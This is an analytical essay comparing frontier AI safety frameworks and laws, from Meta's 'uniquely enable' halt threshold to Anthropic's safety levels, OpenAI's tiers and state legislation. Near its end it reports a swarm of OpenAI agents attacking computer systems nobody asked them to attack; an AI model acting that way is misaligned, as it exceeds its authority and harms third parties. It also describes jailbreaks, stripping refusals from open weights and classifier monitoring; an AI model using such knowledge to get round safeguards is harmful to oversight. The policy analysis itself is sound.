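**Model A** halves the time a team of experts needs to find and exploit a flaw, but it cannot do the whole job. This is significant uplift, so Meta rates the model "high" and withholds it. The main uncertainty is how much help counts as significant, since Meta gives no figure.

For some other scenarios, strong uplift may be enough for a halt. One of the biological scenarios is that a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a novel agent. A model that provided this acceleration could be "critical" even if the group would eventually have succeeded alone. There is almost no difference between the top two tiers in this case, and a halt could come much earlier than the phrase "uniquely enable" suggests.

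**Model B** can find and exploit the flaws without human help, but so can a rival company's model. The scenario could occur without Model B, so on a literal reading the model is not "critical". It does not fit the "high" tier either, because that tier is for models that do not enable any scenario, which leaves "moderate". Meta's definition of an uplift study lets the control group use existing AI models, and people using Model B might do no better than a control group using the rival model. Meta could then release a model capable of the whole attack.

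The result could be very different if the rival model is a closed service that refuses to help attackers. A control group using that service would get little help, whereas anyone who downloaded Model B's weights could remove its refusals. Model B would then give attackers help they could not get elsewhere, and arguably it would uniquely enable the scenario. Whether Meta releases Model B or halts its development may therefore depend on whether Meta counts everything the rival model can do or only what the public can get from it. The framework does not settle this, although Meta's promise to test each model for its planned form of release favours the second approach.

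Meta might even remove the scenario from its framework. If the rival model already makes the outcome achievable, the outcome is no longer "net new", and Meta reserves the right to remove outcomes that stop meeting its criteria.

**Model C** has the same capabilities as Model B, but in this case no other model has them. If Meta plans to publish the weights and cannot prevent misuse, the model is clearly "critical" and development stops. If Meta plans a closed service with effective filters, the classification is less clear. Under one passage, any model that uniquely enables a scenario is "critical", but Meta's table of tiers also requires the risk to be impossible to mitigate in the planned deployment. Meta would still have to pause while it investigated, but the pause might not be long.

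### An equal rival in practice

Meta has already released a model on the grounds that others were equally capable. In September 2025 it published the weights of Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about code. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model posed no risk beyond those already present in the "current AI ecosystem". Meta rated its risk "moderate".

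The May 2026 edition of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares Code World Model with three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, while the others solved between 7 and 11. In a test on ten practice machines, the testers described the weaknesses and supplied the answer whenever a model failed a step, but none of the four models fully broke into any machine. In chemistry and biology, Code World Model performed at or below the level of the others.

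This was an easier case than Model B. None of the four models seemed able to carry out Meta's cyber scenarios, so Meta could also have relied on an inability argument. Meta also compared its model only with others whose weights were public, so it did not use a closed model to justify an open release.

The testers did not retrain the model to remove its safeguards or strengthen harmful abilities, because they assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for an open release, since one expert can retrain the model and share the result with everyone else. The assessment's baseline included a model that Meta had released. If a company's earlier releases count as part of the existing ecosystem, each one makes it easier to argue that the next adds nothing new.

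### Meta's reasons for the high bar

Meta argues that a threshold tied to a catastrophe should need fewer revisions than one tied to a capability, because models' abilities will change as the technology develops but people will still want to prevent the same catastrophes. This is a good reason to write down the outcomes, but a weaker reason to ask whether a model "uniquely" enables them, since the answer can change whenever another company releases a model. The ability that triggers a halt may therefore keep rising for years while the description of the catastrophe stays the same.

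Meta also does not want to "over-ascribe" risk to dual-use abilities such as PhD-level biology, which is an enabling capability for several of its scenarios but also helps medical researchers. This supports testing whether a model helps with a realistic attack, which a company could do without requiring the model to be the only one that can help.

The argument about innovation supports a high threshold most directly. Meta wants to prevent catastrophes "without unduly hindering innovation" in models that do not pose catastrophic risks. Below the "critical" tier, it weighs both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release a model. This implies that benefits no longer count once a model is "critical" and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. A rule that ignores benefits needs a high threshold, because a low one would stop models whose benefits clearly outweighed their dangers.

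That is probably the best case for combining a high threshold with a firm halt. Meta concedes that nobody can measure a model's risks or benefits precisely, and that judgements about them are partly subjective. A company that weighs them afresh each time may always decide that a valuable model is worth the risk. A firm halt removes that choice in the most dangerous cases. It could also stop a developer that would otherwise never halt because other people would bear most of the harm, as in the earlier calculation, but only if the developer keeps its promise.

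Finally, Meta says that starting from outcomes helps it focus on the most urgent dangers instead of many theoretical ones. This is a reasonable way to allocate testing, but it does not show that the dangers left off the list are less serious. Some are missing only because no one has a scenario for them that can be simulated.

### Open weights and the missing middle option

Meta's practice of publishing model weights may explain why its framework has so few steps between releasing a model and stopping work on it. The framework's announcement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Meta Approach to Frontier AI*, calls open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to American leadership in innovation and national security.

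A company that runs a closed service can filter answers, monitor users and block accounts, and it can tighten these controls as a model becomes more capable. It loses most of this control when it publishes the weights. Meta's examples of mitigations are fine-tuning, filters against misuse, restrictions by country or sanctions list, and staged release. Users can undo fine-tuning once they have the weights, and filters and restrictions work only while Meta hosts the model. Staged release gives other people time to prepare, but Meta cannot withdraw the model after the last stage. A company that expects to release its models openly therefore has less use for deployment safeguards that tighten in steps as capability rises.

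This explains a rule against release much better than a rule against development. Users cannot remove the safeguards from a model that never leaves the company, so Meta could withhold the weights and continue its research. Halting development guards against other dangers, such as theft. The halt may also follow from the security rules, which limit access to a handful of experts. Meta's 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, acknowledges that such restrictions are incompatible with active development.

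Other companies' policies are also evidence against a simple link between releasing open weights and committing to halt. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, yet its policy requires added safeguards at "High" and a halt only at "Critical". Several companies that mainly sell closed services have also promised to halt development.

Meta's later practice fits the explanation somewhat better. In 2026 it assessed Muse Spark Contemplating, a system that coordinates several AI agents, for use within its own Meta AI service. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates the system "moderate or lower" for that use, partly because of safeguards carried over from an earlier model. Meta could count those safeguards because it still controlled the service. Open release seems to explain part of the gap in the 2025 framework, but not the decision to put a halt at the top.

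### Criticisms of "uniquely enable"

The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but objected to the narrow wording of the thresholds. One question is whether a model still counts as unique if human experts could do the same thing. Meta has a good answer for some outcomes, because its scenarios specify the attacker. If a scenario concerns people with low or moderate skills, experts' ability to manage without the model does not make the scenario possible for those people. The Center's question about rival models is harder to answer, as Model B shows.

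The group also criticised requiring "all of" the enabling capabilities, but Meta uses that test to decide whether to investigate a possible "critical" model. A model that helps greatly with one step can still give significant uplift, which is enough to prevent its release. The objection is therefore stronger against the halt than against the framework as a whole.

Meta's reasoning about barriers also fails when another model can perform the same scenario, as with Model B. Meta argues that if its model does not uniquely enable a scenario, nobody can use the model to bring about the catastrophe, because an essential part of the route is still blocked. That is true only if the model cannot perform the scenario. Model B can, and because it has an equal, attackers already have one way past the barrier. Releasing Model B would give them a second.

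Comparing models with one another also makes each company's standard depend on everyone else's. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline for the others. Even if a lone halt would achieve little, the second model can still do harm, because releasing it can make an attack cheaper, easier to adapt or harder for any one company to prevent.

Meta could avoid a long halt, even for a model with abilities no other model has, by changing its release plans. The halt applies only when Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the "proposed deployment context", and Meta proposes the context. A company that found an open release too dangerous could instead propose a tightly restricted service, perhaps with safeguards so aggressive that the model was much less useful. If the safeguards worked, this would be a good result, since the company would avoid the danger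 and keep the model. But the company itself would judge whether they worked, and it would lose the model if it decided they did not.

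## The case for early thresholds with graded safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly sell access to closed models, and all three have thresholds at which they tighten their protections and continue development. Because development continues, a company can take this step before it knows whether the danger is real.

Graded safeguards matter most when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so doubt led to stronger safeguards. If the only response were a halt, the same rule would force a company to stop work on every model with inconclusive results, and few companies would write such a rule or keep it.

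### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level has a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. At ASL-2, the baseline, the model refuses dangerous requests and the company can stop opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 protections must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and most attackers without state backing. Anthropic backed these levels with a promise to pause if the protections were not ready.

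Version 2.2 required ASL-3 protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below this threshold not to need them, though the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next most advanced model these protections even if it had not established that they were necessary, because it wanted them ready early and expected to need practice running them.

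That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and the experts who probed it found its behaviour more worrying. Some outside testers reported that it performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, though the results did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold. It also said it might move the model back to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out alongside Opus 4, had improved less, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

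Anthropic also acted early on a different danger, a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed that threshold, the company had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A report takes only some staff time, so the company could produce one without first settling whether the policy required it.

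### What ASL-3 added and what it cost

The ASL-3 deployment protections mainly guard against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards. Making a weapon involves many difficult steps over a long period, so an attacker would need help repeatedly. A single leaked fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin, matters much less.

The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what a user writes and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. Anthropic described which uses were prohibited, which were permissible but close to prohibited ones, and which were clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological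 and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic added slower monitoring that reviews conversations afterwards. It also rewards outsiders who report universal jailbreaks and watches forums and black markets where people trade them. When somebody finds a jailbreak, the company generates many variations on it and retrains a classifier to block them, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Organisations with a legitimate need for the blocked material can apply for an exemption.

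Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the model weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A big model's weights are so large that stealing them over a slow connection may take long enough for someone to notice.

The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, and they need extra computing power. Anthropic called the increase "moderate" and gave no figure, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early research version added 23.7 per cent to computing and refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic. The protections also take staff time, which is harder to measure. Karnofsky's examples include fitting the classifiers into the company's products, dealing with complaints, judging requests for exemptions, and making sure that partners who serve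 Claude on other platforms apply the same rules.

Anthropic also relaxed its security standard shortly before having to meet it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch of Opus 4, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak would make possible more easily than a theft. That may be right, but the timing is awkward. When crossing a threshold triggers safeguards rather than a halt, a company under pressure can weaken the safeguards without changing the threshold.

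### The steps that remain in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. The matching threshold now covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy no longer lists the controls that future levels would need, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. It also no longer contains a general promise to pause.

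A model reaches the next threshold when it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to respond by applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. But in the same policy, it recommends that the industry as a whole do more, with safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. Anthropic therefore promises to do less on its own than it thinks the danger calls for.

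Anthropic's policy has one demanding threshold for models that automate AI research, which requires either replacing all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost or doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences may be sensible. It has not yet added any, even though automated AI research is the danger it has found hardest to define.

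### OpenAI's "High" tier

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. In biology and chemistry, that means giving a novice meaningful help. In cybersecurity, it means removing a bottleneck to scaling attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

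This version, from April 2025, replaced a scale of low, medium, high and critical with two levels, "High" and "Critical". In 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet European law. It kept the older framework in use and has since announced plans to revise it.

OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. The safeguards included training the model to refuse risky requests, classifiers that ran on all traffic, and a process for acting against users who broke the rules. A month earlier, OpenAI had warned that it expected its upcoming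 models to reach this level.

The sequence in cybersecurity was similar. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was planning as though new models could be "High" (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, Bloomberg). The first model it treated as "High" was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. OpenAI again applied the safeguards without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that the model could automate attacks from beginning to end. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also at "High", and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at "Critical".

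In biology, and at first in cybersecurity, OpenAI accepted the burdens of a "High" label on evidence that would hardly have justified a halt. It had a commercial reason to prefer this kind of caution, because it can still sell a model rated "High".

The safeguards have also become more burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring of models at least as capable as Sol whenever they use tools during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If safeguards keep growing at this rate, they will come closer to being a burden that a company has reason to avoid.

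The "High" threshold may also come later than "early" suggests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 revision, notes that the cybersecurity threshold requires automation. A model might greatly increase what human attackers can do well before it automates anything. According to the post, it is also very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its misuse safeguards work.

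### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels. At a critical level, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company added no protections. A model reaches the alert threshold when its result on an easier test shows that it might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The threshold therefore has to be lower if the company tests less often or its models improve faster.

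When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level, consults experts where necessary, and draws up a response plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. The critical level was help that would reduce the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. The company concluded that the model had not reached that level, but that a later one might soon. It released the model, started testing cyber abilities more often, and sped up work on the protections it would need. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction.

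Google DeepMind commits to less when it declares an alert than Anthropic does at ASL-3 or OpenAI does at "High", because its response plan can consist mostly of preparation. That makes an alert easy to declare but gives outsiders less to check. The framework has also become less exact about when to test. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and every three months of further training. In later versions, it promises regular testing without those figures.

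### How an early-warning margin buys time

A company builds a safety margin by using a test that a model should pass well before it becomes dangerous and by limiting how much the model can improve between tests.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had an easy test of this kind for AI research. The company checked whether a model could independently do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't do these tasks won't replace a researcher, so failing the test was enough to rule out the danger. If a model passed, Anthropic should have the ASL-3 security standard in place or nearly so, report on its progress, and begin testing for the real threshold, but passing did not itself trigger ASL-3.

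Anthropic ran its full set of tests when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or when six months of smaller improvements had accumulated. It needed the second rule because a model can improve without a larger training run, for example through further fine-tuning or better tools, and the company had no measure of how much those improvements added.

The original version of the policy also aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the warning should come at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate that version 3.4 uses as an illustration, that buffer would last just under ten months (log 6 / log 9 of a year).

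The developer usually won't get all of that time, because a model may pass the warning level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The table shows how much time is left in the worst case. The last column uses 81-fold yearly growth, the policy's example of progress at double the speed.

| When the developer notices | Growth left before danger | Time left at ninefold growth a year | Time left at 81-fold growth a year |
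|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| At the next test, after a doubling | 3 times | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |
| At the next test, after a fourfold increase | 1.5 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

If the safeguards take six months to build, testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute is too infrequent, even with a sixfold buffer. Testing after every doubling, or roughly every four months, is just enough. If progress then speeds up to the faster rate, the same schedule leaves only three months to build the safeguards, so the developer needs a lower warning level or safeguards already in place. Testing every six months would fail altogether at that rate, because effective compute would grow ninefold between tests and a model could pass both the warning level and the danger level in that time.

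An early warning is useful only if the company uses the time it provides. A company whose only consequence is a halt could also set an early warning, but if it used that time to build protections, its rule would no longer be binary.

The arithmetic also works only if a developer can tell how far below the dangerous capability level its test is set, and Anthropic found that it could not. In a review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that its tests in one area were not designed around the sixfold buffer and that its methods could not produce confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. In October 2024 it replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement to estimate informally how further improvements would affect the results.

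Anthropic had some warning before it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. In October 2024, seven months earlier, it had published its planned safeguards, including the classifiers, the later monitoring and the exemptions. It then saw signs of the danger in Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. A company that started only when it saw those signs would have had about three months to do all the work.

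### What the safeguards achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. But a determined person, unlike a fixed set of prompts, can adapt to a defence. People found a few potentially effective jailbreaks against the version meant for Opus 4 through the rewards programme and other testing, and Anthropic says it found ways to fix them.

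Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of jailbreak resistance without a policy very much like the one it had. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. The policy also helped settle disagreements between departments with other priorities, because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to the goal. Without it, he suggests, some teams would have worked on the problem and others would not, and the protection would have been weak because so many things have to go right at once.

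This is the best evidence that a graded policy can spur a company to build safeguards, but it comes from someone who helped design the policy, and we can't know what Anthropic would have done without it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were working on similar protections at about the same time. They had similar policies, which may have spurred that work, but public concern about biological weapons and the prospect of regulation could also have prompted all three companies to act. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

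He considers the effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, but it also concentrated their work on protecting the weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. He worries that more ordinary security work suffered. Employees also disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to stop a skilled insider. A public target can make a company work hard on whatever it measures, which may be the wrong thing.

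The urgency that had surrounded ASL-3 disappeared at the next level. ASL-4 would probably have required protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in the time likely to be available without pausing or nearly pausing development. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement stayed far off. He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Graded safeguards can therefore prompt early action only while the company can see how to build the next set.

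Since February 2026, Anthropic has published dated safety goals in a separate roadmap, without promising to delay its models if it misses them. One goal was an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its rewards programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with rewards programmes for its biological weapons classifiers, and met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. So a company can meet a safety goal without the threat of a halt, although Anthropic was already moderately confident of reaching this one when it chose it.

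None of this shows that the safeguards prevented an attack. They might have stopped an attacker without anyone hearing about it, or there might have been no attacker.

### When warnings come too often

One objection, which has some merit, is that models that pose no danger will cross an early threshold and people will stop paying attention. Once a company's best model has passed a threshold, nearly all its later ones will too, so the label no longer distinguishes one model from another. The ASL-3 activation also didn't resolve how high the risk was. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Nor did the first crossing alarm governments.

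But a classifier blocks the same answers whether or not the public is still interested, and a company can reasonably install one even if most warnings are false. Suppose that 2 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about one flagged model in 17 is dangerous. With the invented costs used earlier (1000 for the catastrophe, 100 for a halt, and 5 for safeguards that prevent four-fifths of the harm), ignoring a flag has an expected cost of about 58, adding safeguards reduces this to about 17, and halting costs 100. The company would therefore be right to add safeguards at every flag, although halting each time would cost more than ignoring the flags.

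The calculation leaves out burdens that build up over time. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but it made them permanent policy instead. A false alarm can therefore burden legitimate researchers for years, and each new layer of protection adds to computing costs. Companies could limit these burdens by publishing what evidence would lead them to remove a safeguard as well as to add one.

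Frequent warnings can also take up the time of the people who must respond to them. Anthropic used to retest its models every three months, but found that its teams were rushing to complete tests when they could have been improving them, so it moved to six months in October 2024. In the same revision, it decided that it had set one threshold too low. Its policy had previously required stricter safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive without human help, but Anthropic concluded that early forms of this ability did not need ASL-3 and made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards might have made the same change. In this case, Anthropic kept the warning and made the required response less demanding, which is a better way to deal with a sensitive threshold than raising it.

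## The case for halting rules set outside the company

The developers discussed so far write their own thresholds, decide what happens when a model crosses one, run most of the tests, and would bear the losses from a halt. Some critics think this arrangement is the underlying problem, and that neither a higher threshold nor a milder consequence can fix it. They object to thresholds so extreme that a model may meet them only when it is too late to act. They also object to graded safeguards, because a company can keep adding protections without ever reaching a level at which it has to stop. The earlier calculation gives them some support, because the developer that bore only a fifth of the harm never chose to halt once it had safeguards.

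### Estimating the total risk

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, compare five company policies with risk management in older industries such as oil, nuclear power and spaceflight. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, but it presents only the writers' own views. They argue that a policy should include an estimate of the total risk a developer's work poses to society, and that the work should halt when this risk exceeds the expected benefit. None of the five policies, which date from 2023 to early 2025, stated how much residual risk the company would accept.

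A capability threshold covers only dangers that somebody has foreseen. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they will fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, detect it, or protect against it. If the chances were independent, a company with a 90 per cent chance of success at each of these three steps would succeed at all of them only 73 per cent of the time.

Their example is Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive models, a danger the company left out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. The three writers reply that a low estimate of the risk would justify leaving it out, but not ignorance of the risk. The same objection applies to Meta's rule that an outcome must be possible to simulate.

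Collman and colleagues also differ from Karnofsky on incentives. His account implies that a milder consequence would make a company's assessments more honest. They expect the distortion to persist, because an honest total would discourage investors and lead politicians to ask whether these companies should exist. If they are right, replacing halts with safeguards would solve only part of the problem. However, they infer this motive from gaps in the policies, and some of those gaps may instead result from the lack of past AI catastrophes.

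The three writers accept that the number may be a guess and want it published so that others can challenge it. Outside challenge matters because a company estimating its own total risk has even more room for convenient assumptions than one reporting a test score. Publication would not settle whether to halt. The writers think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, so their rule already requires a halt, but someone who thought the risk tiny could apply the same rule and carry on.

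### Red lines

Outright prohibitions would also take the decision from the company. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its signatories want the agreement to build on companies' voluntary promises, such as those made in Seoul, and to hold every advanced developer to the same thresholds, with ways to verify and enforce it. The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments, which could prohibit certain uses of AI or certain behaviour by the systems themselves.

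An earlier statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, is more specific. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They also said that no system should carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could do any of the other things.

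The scientists' "substantially increase" is a much lower bar than Meta's "uniquely enable", and is closer to the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI add safeguards and continue. So people who would not bear the losses from a halt set a prohibition at roughly the level of danger where companies add safeguards, as critics of self-regulation would predict. But the scientists' statement was not binding, so they could use a low threshold without consequence. They also left open whether a model that could help with a weapon, but reliably refused to, would cross the line.

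### What European law leaves to the developer

The European Union comes closest to a legal rule on halting. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the developer must reduce them before continuing, for example by adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model.

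The developer decides what "acceptable" means. It must divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, or justify some other criterion. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. Before putting the model on the market, it also sends the Commission's AI Office its reasons for going ahead and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Few company policies had required a statement of those conditions, which gives outsiders something definite to check later.

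The Code therefore fixes the consequence of crossing a threshold but lets the company that would bear it set the threshold. Apart from the addition of a regulator, this is the arrangement critics object to. Under the AI Act, the regulator, the European Commission, can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern the European market, so they would do little about a dangerous model that a company kept inside its offices in California.

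### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

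This definition avoids a weakness in Meta's because a model only has to contribute materially to the harm, not be essential to it. The law disregards information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than another general AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one, and Model B from the earlier example would still count.

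SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds and safeguards, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, but it does not require any company to halt. A promise to halt is legally binding only if it is in the company's framework, and the company can remove it by publishing the change and a justification. The penalty for breaking the promise is up to $1 million per violation, far less than a halt would cost. The law gives companies a small extra reason to word a halt narrowly or leave it out, because a company that never promised to halt cannot break the law by continuing.

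New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Even that version restricted only deployment, so a company could have kept developing the model in private.

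Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the bar and brought most of the text into line with California's. Starting in January 2027, large developers must instead publish and follow a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee the developers. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

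### Whether lawmakers chose extreme thresholds too

If severe consequences always push thresholds upward, laws that block a model should define the danger more narrowly than laws that only require a report. Two other texts help with the comparison: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the federal bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent to block a model's release or use.

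| Rule | Size of harm | Degree of risk | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | Unreasonable | No release |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Unreasonable | No deployment |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Foreseeable and material | Published framework, incident reports |
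| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Foreseeable and imminent | A court may block release or use |

The harm thresholds in these bills and laws hardly vary with the severity of the consequence. New York halved its casualty threshold when it removed its ban on deployment, as the argument would predict, but it was copying California at the time. SB 1047 would have barred release, yet its damage threshold was half that of the law that requires only paperwork and reports. All these texts concern very large harms, probably because their drafters wanted to avoid regulating ordinary products.

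The required degree of risk varies more. A small chance of killing 100 people could well be "unreasonable", so the two bills containing a bar that legislators passed did not demand near-certainty. Anthropic's draft comes much closer. In this small sample, the extreme test came from the party that a block would harm, rather than from lawmakers who attached a severe consequence. The draft's wording may also have another explanation, since courts often want evidence of imminent harm before they issue an emergency order.

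The draft angered many people who favour AI regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July. He argued that the draft might even make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under current law. The draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Stanciuc reports that it also lets outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

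Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, head of the company's federal affairs team, as saying that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because a bill that a company circulates tends to become the starting point for bargaining. If a company writes the statute, moving a threshold from its own policy into law does not separate the rule-maker from the company that bears the cost of a halt.

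### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had by then called for slower development across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies and democratic governments agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

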